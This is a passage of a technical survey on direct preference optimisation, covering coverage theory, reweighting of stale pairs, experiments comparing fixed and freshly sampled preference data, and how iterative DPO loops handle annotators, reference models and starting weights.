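The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it directly requires sampling from the policy. Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DPO on incomplete data can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. They propose HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and samples new, unlabelled responses only to compute a KL penalty. On summarisation, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model.

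HyPO needs extra computing time but no new labels. In the three-response example, it would favour the A-heavy policy, which is the right choice if C is bad. If C is the best response, the penalty would limit how much probability the policy gives it, and only a new comparison could reveal the mistake.

### Coverage and the value of new batches

Coverage is how well the sampled responses represent those the ideal policy would give. Song and colleagues prove that DPO on fixed data needs a very strong form of coverage. For every possible policy and response, the probability the policy gives the response, divided by the probability the reference model gives it, must stay within a workable limit. In the three-response example the limit is 10, since a policy could raise C from 0.1 to 1. For a language model the limit is extremely large, because the model gives most long texts a tiny probability.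 RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Xiong and colleagues likewise argue, informally, that DPO would need unlimited data covering every prompt and response to be sure of reaching the ideal policy.

Kim and colleagues study how coverage changes when each batch comes from the latest policy. They use a simplified policy, known as a linear softmax:

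$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numerical features of the response, and θ is a list of weights to learn. If one feature is politeness and the two responses in every pair are equally polite, we can't learn how much weight politeness should have from any number of labels.

Their definition of coverage therefore compares how much the features vary. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of a policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of the ideal policy π* by a sampling policy π is the smallest number C for which

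$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

This means that for every feature, and every weighted combination of features, the variance under the ideal policy is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. Lower values are better, and C is 1 when the two policies are the same. A large value means that the ideal policy's responses differ from one another in ways that the sampled responses rarely do. Kim and colleagues write C*(r) for the worst coverage of any policy whose weights are within distance r of the ideal weights. It can't exceed e^(2r), so a policy close enough to the ideal is guaranteed to have good coverage.

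Their lower bound applies to any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting policy, including ordinary DPO. Let R be the largest distance allowed between the starting weights and the ideal ones. In the worst case, the error in the learned weights after n pairs is at least on the order of √(C*(R)/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many pairs. Poor coverage increases C*(R), which raises the number of pairs needed at every level of accuracy. If the pairs came from another model, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's in the bound.

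When each batch comes from the updated policy, coverage can improve between rounds. If the error is r_k before a round with n new pairs, the error afterwards satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C^*(r_k)}{n}$$

up to factors that don't depend on coverage. The first batch has the same poor coverage as a fixed dataset. If it is large enough to bring the policy closer to the ideal, the next batch has better coverage, so the same number of labels reduces the error further. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

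To bring the error down to ε, the total numbers of labelled pairs are

$$n_{\text{fixed}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{C^*(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad n_{\text{fresh}} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C^*(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

The symbol Ω means "at least on the order of", and Õ means "at most on the order of, ignoring logarithmic factors". With fixed data, the factor for poor coverage, C*(R), is multiplied by the factor for high accuracy, 1/ε². With fresh batches, C*(R) is multiplied only by the logarithm of R/ε, which reflects the number of rounds. If C*(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 1,000,000 pairs for fixed data and about 39,000 for fresh batches, leaving out the constants and hidden logarithmic factors. The hidden factors could change these figures a lot, but the gap widens as the target error shrinks.

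The result depends on several assumptions:

- Annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they reflect some other set of preferences, the policy converges to those.
- The policy is a linear softmax with fixed features, and some setting of its weights gives the ideal policy.
- Each batch is at least roughly as large as C*(R). If the starting policy almost never gives a good response, that may be an impractical number of labels, and repeated rounds don't avoid it.
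- The true rewards stay within moderate bounds, and the ideal policy's responses vary somewhat in every feature.

Real language models learn their own features, which change during training, so the formulas can't predict how many labels a project will need. The lower bound also applies to deliberately difficult cases, and ordinary datasets may do better. The theory is more useful for explaining why a modest number of new labels can help more than a large number of old ones.

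Kim and colleagues also show that fixed data isn't always a disadvantage. They design a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that varies the features as informatively as possible, and draw half of each batch from it. In theory, this removes the dependence on coverage and reaches the target in two rounds. The design requires optimising over the possible responses to every prompt, which is difficult for a language model. But the theoretical result suggests that stored pairs fall behind mainly because of the responses they leave out, and less because of their age.

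### Reweighting stale pairs

Importance sampling is meant to make old pairs approximate fresh ones without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues use it to compute weights for retraining a reward model. Nguyen and colleagues weight the DPO loss in the same way, using the product of the two responses' ratios of current probability to reference probability.

If the reference model generated the pairs and could produce everything the current policy can, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on newly sampled and labelled pairs. The squared term in their argument above then matches the KL penalty again.

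But the average can be extremely noisy. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where tokens are the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time, so small changes compound. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the response becomes about 52 times as likely. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 2,750, while a pair whose tokens all became 2% less likely has a weight of about 0.0003, so a handful of pairs can dominate training.

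Every remedy for the noise gives up some accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights at a maximum value. Ackermann and colleagues flatten them, and mention another option, dividing by a mixture of the old and current policies so that no weight can grow without limit. Ordinary DPO on stored pairs is the extreme case, since it sets every weight to one. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that dropping the weights removes this source of noise but introduces a bias, which grows as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the data.

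Capped weights helped in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On summarisation with a small β, ordinary DPO peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then declined, while the weighted version kept improving or held steady. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as judge, the weighted version won 74.0% of comparisons against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with 71.1% for DPO. Anthropic's own models had written the responses in that dataset, so dividing by the reference model's probabilities didn't give true importance weights. This problem is common with public datasets, because developers often can't access the model that wrote the responses.

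The method may work mostly by slowing training. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average weight fell during training, so more and more pairs had little influence, and they compare the effect to early stopping. In the three-response example, the pair comparing A with B also has little weight under the C-heavy policy, 0.6 × 0.025 = 0.015, so it has almost no effect on further training. This limits the harm the pair can do, but whatever its weight, it provides no information about whether C is a good response.

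## What comparisons of fixed and fresh preference data show

In theory, a policy should learn more from pairs it has just generated than from pairs stored in advance. This is hard to test because iterative DPO usually differs from ordinary DPO in several ways. The responses are newer, and a reward model often labels them. The two responses in a pair may be the best and worst of eight samples, and the reference model is usually updated every round. Any of these differences could raise the win rate, so the most useful experiments change as few of them as possible.

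### The findings of 2024

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran DPO fully online. At every training step, the current policy wrote two responses to a prompt, a separate language model picked the better one, and the policy trained on that pair. Human raters preferred the resulting models to those from offline DPO and from RLHF. Because every step used both new responses and a new judgement, the experiment measured their combined effect.

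In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the possible causes of that gap. Their offline and online runs began with the same preference data. A preference model trained on that data labelled the online runs' responses, so the online runs had no extra human judgements, but they still did better. To test whether this was because they had seen a better range of responses, the researchers shuffled the pairs from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. That policy still did worse than the online one. Offline training also produced policies that were better at ranking two given responses but worse at writing good ones. One would expect this if a policy can fit its stored pairs while moving probability to responses outside them.

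Tajwar and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that on-policy sampling helped most when the starting policy rarely gave the best responses. Offline training was much more competitive when the starting policy already gave good responses fairly often. In later experiments, the benefit of on-policy sampling also depended on the starting policy, though not always in the same direction.

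### How much comes from a separate preference model

A preference model trained on a dataset can't contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does, so it is surprising that labeling new responses with the model should work better than training directly on the dataset. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that earlier work overlooked the quality of the preference model.

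The experiments used single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with about 4,700 training prompts. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model relabelled the pairs and later judged the results, so its preferences served as the ground truth. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Offline DPO trained on the relabelled pairs. Iterative DPO first used the same pairs to train a reward model, initialised from the same checkpoint as the policy, and then ran three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and the policy trained on those pairs. The gold model did not label any of the new responses.

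Iterative DPO performed better at both model sizes. The separate reward model predicted probabilities closer to the true ones than the offline DPO policy's implicit reward did, and it was more accurate at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses.

One likely reason is that the implicit reward overfits more easily. A separate reward model compresses each response into a single score through a small final layer, while DPO's implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token. When the researchers trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model on randomly assigned labels, DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, which means it memorised them. The separate reward model's loss stayed near the level of guessing.

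This suggested a way to use the better model without generating anything. Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) trains the separate model on the stored pairs and then uses its probabilities to soften the labels. Let p̂ be the separate model's probability that the chosen response is better, and let p_π be the probability that DPO computes from the policy's log-ratios. The loss for a pair is

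$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -q\log p_\pi-(1-q)\log(1-p_\pi), \qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With α = 0 and p̂ = 0.6, the loss is lowest when p_π is also 0.6, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41 between the implicit rewards. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin as long as training continued, even on a pair that annotators found nearly tied.

The table gives win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, according to the gold reward model:

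| Method | Against the starting model | Against the dataset's chosen responses | Average | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | 41.2% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | 61.8% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO and, on average, closed half of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, which is fair when both are compared with the starting model. But when both were compared with the dataset's chosen responses, iterative DPO was almost eight points ahead.

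Another experiment kept the iterative loop but used the policy's own implicit reward to label the new responses. The average win rate was 66.8%, 5.9 points lower than with the separate preference model. That model accounts for between half and about 60% of the gap, depending on the experiment. The rest could come from fresh responses, from choosing the best and worst of eight, or from both. Running DP3O's soft labels inside the iterative loop gave the highest average, 74.3%, so the benefits of soft labels and the loop add up to some extent.

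The gold model and the separate reward model both followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which may have made the separate model look more accurate than it was. When a language model supplied the true preferences instead, the separate model still predicted them more accurately than two small judge models did. DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller on larger policies. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own, DP3O raised the win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. These win rates are length-controlled, meaning they correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

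Iterative DPO also depended heavily on the quality of the original labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of them, its average fell to 54.4%, still above offline DPO's 49.1% but below DP3O's 59.6%. When they flipped 45%, leaving labels only slightly better than chance, offline DPO averaged 37.6% and iterative DPO 11.3%. After three rounds, the iterative policy won 17% of comparisons with the model it had started from. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses helps when the scores are good, but when they are bad it probably selects the responses with the largest scoring errors.

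### When the policy's own responses are the worse choice

Using a separate model in that experiment changed both the annotator and the labelling method. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the annotator the same and changed only the source of the responses. The annotator was PairRM, a small model trained to compare answers, and all prompts came from UltraFeedback. For the off-policy set, PairRM relabelled UltraFeedback's existing response pairs, which various other models had written. For the on-policy set, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt and PairRM chose between them.

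The researchers trained each model for two rounds, trying all four orders of on-policy and off-policy data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | Start | One round, dataset pairs | One round, own pairs | Best two-round order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | Own, then own: 44.5% |
| Zephyr-7B (fine-tuned only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | Dataset, then own: 33.3% |
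| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | Dataset twice: 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | Dataset twice: 9.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | Own, then dataset: 2.8% |

Llama-3, which had already been through RLHF, gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset's. Zephyr had been through only supervised fine-tuning and gained more than twice as much from the dataset's responses as from its own. The other three results are less convincing because those models' win rates barely changed in the first round, and sampling error alone is roughly 0.8 points at a win rate of 5% on 805 prompts.

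After one round of training on the dataset, Zephyr's own responses became the better training data. A second round on those responses added 12.5 points, while a second round on the dataset added only 3.0. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second round on the dataset repeated pairs the policy had already trained on.

For a third set of pairs, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write both responses to each prompt, which made the pairs off-policy for Zephyr. Like Zephyr's own pairs, these had low contrast, meaning that a model gave the two responses similar log-probabilities. A GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama responses to the dataset's chosen ones about 59% of the time, after correction for length.

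In the first round, Llama-3's pairs raised Zephyr to 13.5%, almost exactly the same as Zephyr's own pairs did, so freshness made no visible difference. The dataset's more varied pairs worked much better than either. In the second round, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points and Zephyr's own added 12.5. Zephyr was still the weaker model on AlpacaEval, so better responses are unlikely to explain the extra four points. This is probably the study's cleanest evidence for freshness, although it comes from one model and a single run.

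Sun and colleagues suggest that a policy first needs varied data to learn what the annotator likes, and later needs high-quality responses to refine what it has learned. They also propose a way to tell which stage a policy has reached, using only a few thousand prompts. The annotator compares the policy's responses with the dataset's responses to the same prompts, and the developers train on whichever set wins more often. Before the first round, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the results above.

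The test can be wrong. After a round of training on its own pairs, Zephyr's responses beat the dataset's 58% of the time, but training on the dataset still improved the model by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for its own pairs.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, provide a second check on the role of response quality. Their paper introduces a method that trains on individual rewards instead of pairs, but it also includes many DPO runs. The researchers compared pairs from two datasets with pairs that the starting policy had written, using the best and worst of six responses. Magpie-Air contains responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was stronger than either starting model. UltraFeedback's responses were weaker than the starting models' own. A reward model called ArmoRM labelled all the pairs and scored the trained policies on new prompts:

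| Starting model | Dataset | Score before DPO | After DPO on dataset pairs | After DPO on own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (Tülu 3, fine-tuned only) | Magpie-Air | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.176 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Magpie-Air | 0.160 | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| Llama 8B (Tülu 3, fine-tuned only) | UltraFeedback | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.149 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.148 |

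Training on pairs of the model's own responses worked better than training on the dataset's pairs in three of four comparisons. The exception was the weaker of the two starting models on the stronger dataset, where the model had the most to learn from the dataset's responses. When this model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's chosen responses, the advantage of the dataset's pairs shrank from 0.014 to about 0.004. The fine-tuning may have already taught the model much of what it would otherwise have learned from those pairs.

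The better choice of training responses also depends on how far the policy is allowed to move. In tests of the paper's own method on Llama and Magpie-Air, the policy's responses worked better with a strong KL penalty, but the best results overall came from the dataset's responses with a very weak penalty. A weak penalty lets the policy move far enough to adopt the stronger model's style. Matrenok and colleagues warn that this setting suits narrow research benchmarks better than large training pipelines that have to preserve many skills.

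All of these runs used a single round of sampling, so they compare two kinds of starting data and can't show what a second batch would have added.

### Freshness or a moving reference model

In most iterative methods, the reference model changes along with the data. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) found that much of the apparent benefit of fresh data can come from changes to the training procedure.

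The first comparison of offline and online DPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was well matched. ArmoRM scored the responses for both methods, and both trained on about the same number of pairs. Offline DPO used 10,000 stored pairs. Online DPO sampled eight responses to each prompt from the current policy, kept the best and worst, and repeated this every 1,024 prompts. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.1% for offline DPO and 25.0% for online DPO.

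The researchers then made two changes to offline DPO and left the data alone:

- At every step, they replaced the reference model with the policy as it had been one step earlier.
- They limited how much each token could count. If the policy's probability for a token was less than 0.22 times or more than 4.48 times the reference model's, the loss used the limit instead.

With these changes, offline DPO reached 24.8%, practically the same as online DPO. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, but neither change was enough alone. Timing also mattered, since an existing method that updates the reference model only occasionally, and after the policy's step instead of before it, did much worse.

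The paper derives these changes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities, but the experimental result doesn't depend on that explanation. A simpler explanation is that a reference model one step behind keeps the log-ratios close to zero, where the DPO loss best approximates the KL penalty it came from. However, nothing then keeps the policy near its original starting point. Ackermann and colleagues saw a similar benefit from moving the reference model forward in RLHF.

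The online runs also reloaded their reference model from the latest policy each time they sampled, so the original seven-point gap does not isolate the effect of fresh responses.

A larger experiment with Gemma-2-27B-Instruct makes it possible to separate the source of the responses from the training changes. The model's length-controlled win rate was 45.9% before training:

| Who wrote the responses | Standard DPO | DPO with both changes |
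|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 48.6% | 56.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.6% | 67.5% |
| The policy, sampled repeatedly | 66.5% | |

Better outside responses added about eight points under standard DPO, and the training changes added another 11. Offline DPO needed both to match online DPO, and matched it only when win rates were corrected for length. Without that correction, the win rate was 74.2% for online DPO and 61.4% for offline DPO.

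Liu and colleagues also found that they could predict which stored responses would work from the average log-probability per token that the reference model gave each response before training. Policies trained on pairs in the lowest quarter were significantly worse than those trained on the rest. So the policy doesn't have to write the responses itself, but they should be responses it might plausibly have written, which is close to what fresh data is supposed to provide.

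The changes also helped with stale data in mathematics, where the researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled new answers 1/64 as often as usual. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, while the modified version matched the fully online run's accuracy of 59.3%. With a small model, however, updating the reference at every step caused training to collapse, so the researchers updated it every 12 to 24 steps.

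### Delta learning and Olmo 3

The strongest challenge to the need for fresh responses comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter policy without any. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger of these two models wrote the better answer, so no annotator compared the responses.

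The result matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same base, on 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's developers had relied on much stronger models for supervision. Supervised fine-tuning on such weak responses could make a policy worse, but training on the difference in quality between them, the "delta" in the name, improved it.

If the larger model reasons more carefully or follows instructions more closely, DPO can push the policy in that direction, even beyond the larger model's own level. The policy could also generalise in the wrong direction, as with the mediocre datasets that Song and colleagues discussed. A consistent gap between two models may reduce that risk and limit likelihood displacement by keeping the two responses in a pair from being too alike.

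The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning at full scale in Olmo 3 (2025), a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. Training the models further to imitate the chosen responses hurt performance, as in the smaller experiments, while DPO on the pairs improved it.

Olmo 3 shows that a DPO stage with fixed pairs from outside models can produce a competitive model, but it doesn't show that fresh pairs would have been worse. After DPO, its developers used reinforcement learning to train the model on its own responses, so the full recipe did include on-policy data.

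### Which explanations survive

Fresh preference data does have an advantage, but only under some conditions. Zephyr's second round suggests that pairs of a policy's own responses can be more useful than similar pairs from a somewhat stronger model, though its first round shows no such benefit. Most published comparisons probably overstate the effect, because the gains they attribute to freshness include those from updating the reference model or from selecting the best and worst of many samples.

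The evidence that annotator quality matters is stronger. Zhang and colleagues changed only the annotator in an otherwise identical loop and saw a large difference in results. Training on near-random labels was worse than not training at all. A team with a poor annotator should therefore expect to gain more from improving it than from running extra rounds.

It is harder to assess how much the quality of the chosen responses matters. Stronger outside responses helped Gemma-2-27B and the weaker Llama model, but delta learning works with chosen responses that are worse than the policy's own. It seems that a clear, consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses can make up for low quality. A policy with little training may learn very little from two good responses that hardly differ.

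The policy's starting point largely determines which of these matters most. Tajwar and colleagues expected on-policy sampling to help most when good responses were rare under the starting policy, but in that situation Zephyr and the weaker Llama model did better with outside pairs. The two are compatible if sampling has to produce at least some good responses before an annotator can reward them. When it almost never does, another model can supply them more easily. Once the policy's responses regularly beat the stored ones, the policy has less to learn from the stored pairs, and collecting new samples makes more sense.

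## How DPO is run in rounds

Iterative DPO puts the ordinary DPO loss inside a loop that keeps replacing the pairs. One round usually goes like this:

1. Take a share of the training prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy. Published recipes use anything from 2 to 30.
3. Have an annotator score or compare the responses.
4. Form preference pairs, often from the best and worst response to each prompt, and drop prompts on which the responses tie.
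5. Decide which model the policy will start from and which model will serve as the reference.
6. Train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss.
7. Go back to the first step with the new policy and the next share of the prompts.

When DPO is run in rounds, generation, labelling and training are separate jobs, which is much of the method's appeal. A team can generate a batch of responses with fast inference software, score them, and only then load the policy and the reference model for training.

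Published recipes differ mainly in the annotator, the reference model and the starting weights.

### Where the labels come from

People often call DPO reward-model-free because its loss contains no reward model, and that is accurate for one round on a stored dataset. In a loop, every round produces thousands of new responses that still need to be compared. Most published loops therefore use an explicit annotator, very often a reward model trained with the same loss that RLHF uses. This reward model labels a batch once per round, whereas in PPO it would score responses throughout training. The policy still learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

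Annotators differ in price and in the errors they pass on to the policy:

| Annotator | Cost of another round | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pay and waiting time for every pair | Disagreement, especially on near-ties |
| Fixed reward model | One pass through the model per response | The same blind spots every round, on text less and less like its training data |
| Reward model updated each round | Scoring, retraining and a source of new labels | Mistakes in the new labels, which may be the loop's own |
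| Separate language model as judge | A generated judgement per response or comparison | The judge's tastes, and coarse scores that leave good responses tied |
| The policy as judge | The same, without a second model | Blind spots common to the writer and the judge |
| The policy's DPO log-ratios | One pass each through the policy and its reference | Errors learned from the first preference dataset |
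| Automatic answer check | Almost nothing once correct answers exist | Right answers reached by bad reasoning |

Few open projects can pay people to label every round. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained on public preference data in place of human labellers. They conjecture that this works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that writes them. Zhang and colleagues' experiments fit that idea, since a separate model trained on the same pairs improved the loop.

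### What the reference model does over several rounds

In the first round, the reference model is normally the starting policy, π₀. From the second round on, developers can keep π₀ as the reference or replace it with the latest policy. This choice changes the policy that training aims for.

Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward r, that β stays the same, and that every round trains to the exact optimum. Each round then multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. If the reference moves forward every time, the factors accumulate:

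$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta}$$

The last expression is the optimal policy for the original objective with β/T in place of β. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same target policy as one round at β = 0.033. If the reference stays at π₀, the target is π₀ exp(r/β), normalized, for any number of rounds, so new batches improve the estimate of r without changing the target.

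Suppose two responses are equally likely under π₀, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.1. With a fixed reference, the better response should have 73% of the pair's combined probability in every round. With a moving reference, its share should rise from 73% in the first round to 88% in the second and 95% in the third. Annotation errors compound in the same way. If the annotator overrates a response by 0.1, three rounds with a moving reference make it about 20 times as probable as it should be, relative to a correctly rated response.

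With a reward gap of 0.1, annotators choose the better response 52.5% of the time. A policy that has reached the fixed-reference target also predicts 52.5%, so the average gradient from new labels is zero. Updating the reference to the current policy resets both log-ratios to zero and the predicted preference to 50%. The next batch of labels then pushes the policy further in the same direction, even though annotators' preference is no stronger than before.

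Resetting the reference each round limits how far the policy moves in that round, but not how far it moves in total. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues keep π₀ as the reference throughout. They observe that resetting the reference each round resembles a policy-gradient method that maximises the reward with no KL penalty. In the idealised case, a team could reset the reference each round and still finish at the one-round target by multiplying β by the number of rounds.

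In practice, iterative DPO departs from this derivation in two ways. Training often stops after a few hundred steps, so the policy moves only part of the way to each round's target. The labels also rarely follow Bradley–Terry probabilities. If a reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, the labels are deterministic, and DPO keeps widening the margin for as long as training continues. A fixed reference therefore constrains the policy less than you would expect from the formula, and how far the policy moves depends on the number of training steps as well as β.

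Even in RLHF, which explicitly penalizes divergence from the initial model, policies move far from it. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's runs, in which the average ratio of a response's new probability to its original one exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion.

Updating the reference is still worthwhile, because it accounted for most of the apparent advantage of online DPO in the *Humanline* experiments. How far the policy can safely move from π₀ probably depends on the annotator. Moving far is less risky with an answer checker than with a reward model whose scores become less reliable with distance.

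### Continuing or restarting

The starting weights are chosen separately from the reference model. They affect the result in practice, though with exact training they wouldn't, because the loss and the reference determine the optimum. In RLHF, Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model every round.

Most iterative DPO recipes continue from the last policy instead. Dong and colleagues did this while keeping π₀ as the reference. They found that it halved the training time compared with restarting, with no loss of performance. The saving is expected, because a policy that restarts has to train on the earlier batches again. Over three rounds it trains on six batches in all (one, then two, then three), while a policy that continues trains on three.

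*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* combines the two approaches. Within one pass through the prompts, the policy continued from its latest weights. For a second pass over the same prompts, training restarted from the original policy and reward model to reduce the risk of overfitting to repeated prompts, and the trained versions served only to produce better data. Both models improved again.

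### A fixed reward model: RLHF Workflow

Dong and colleagues wanted to give open projects a recipe they could reproduce. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on public instruction data to get π₀, then ran three rounds with 20,000 new prompts in each. For each prompt, they sampled half of the policy's responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, which gives less varied text. The paper gives the number of responses per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another. They used the reward model to pick the best and worst responses, then trained the policy on these pairs with β = 0.1.

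The researchers had also trained a model that compares two responses directly. It judged reasoning more accurately than the reward model, scoring 94.7% against 86.4% on the reasoning part of a standard test. They still used the reward model, partly because it scores responses one at a time. Ranking 16 responses to a prompt takes 16 scores, while comparing every pair would take 120 judgements.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder, mostly technical prompts that also uses a language model as judge:

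| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B as annotator | 20.7% | 24.3% |

In the last row, the annotator is UltraRM-13B, an existing reward model with weaker reasoning and a stronger preference for long answers. Using it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.6 points, more than the 8.8 points that separated iterative from offline DPO. So with the poorer annotator, three rounds of new responses did slightly worse on that benchmark than no new responses.

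The main recipe did little harm to performance on other benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 74.2% after fine-tuning to 80.7%, while the score on a coding test fell from 65.2% to 64.6%. Dong and colleagues doubt that 60,000 prompts taught the model new skills, and think the loop helped it use skills it already had.

### Updating the reward model as well

*Mutual-Taught* keeps the same loop but retrains the reward model between policy updates, without any new labels from outside. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter reward model and about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split into three parts:

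1. On one part, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy with its previous version as the reference and β = 0.01.
2. On another part, the old and new policies each answer the same prompts. The method assumes that the new policy's answer is better and trains the reward model on these pairs, along with pairs from the first step. It drops a pair if the current reward model strongly prefers the old answer.
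3. On the remaining part, the policy trains again, this time with labels from the updated reward model.

The method saves a copy of the policy every 50 steps, compares each copy with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts, and keeps the one that wins most often according to the reward model. The loop ends if the best copy wins less than 60% of the time.

In *Mutual-Taught*, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first update and 54.1% after the second. Iterative DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% after three updates, although it trained the policy on all the prompts and *Mutual-Taught* used only two-thirds of them. Offline DPO, with pairs from the starting policy and the same frozen reward model, reached 44.3%.

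Updating the reward model accounts for only part of *Mutual-Taught*'s 6.9-point lead over iterative DPO. *Mutual-Taught* was already 4.8 points ahead after the first policy update, before the reward model had changed. Its learning rate was higher, and choosing the best checkpoint may also have helped. In a smaller, cleaner test, the researchers trained a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a single round of DPO and changed only the reward model. The win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the version updated once, and 46.8% with the version updated twice.

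The assumption that newer answers are better is the weak point, because the evidence for it comes from the reward model that trained the newer policy. If the policy has exploited an error in that model's scores, retraining reinforces the exploit, and the filter can't detect it because it uses the same scores.

Outside labels reduce the circularity. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a reward model that scores each step of a maths solution. In every round, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, checked about 7,500 of the policy's latest solutions, and they updated the reward model by training it on the results. Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four maths benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 62.7%, then 64.0%, then 65.8%. The reward model also became better at finding wrong steps.

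### The policy as its own annotator

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model both to write responses and to grade them, since a policy that can follow instructions can also be instructed to grade. The model was Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses out of five. The policy then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair. The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

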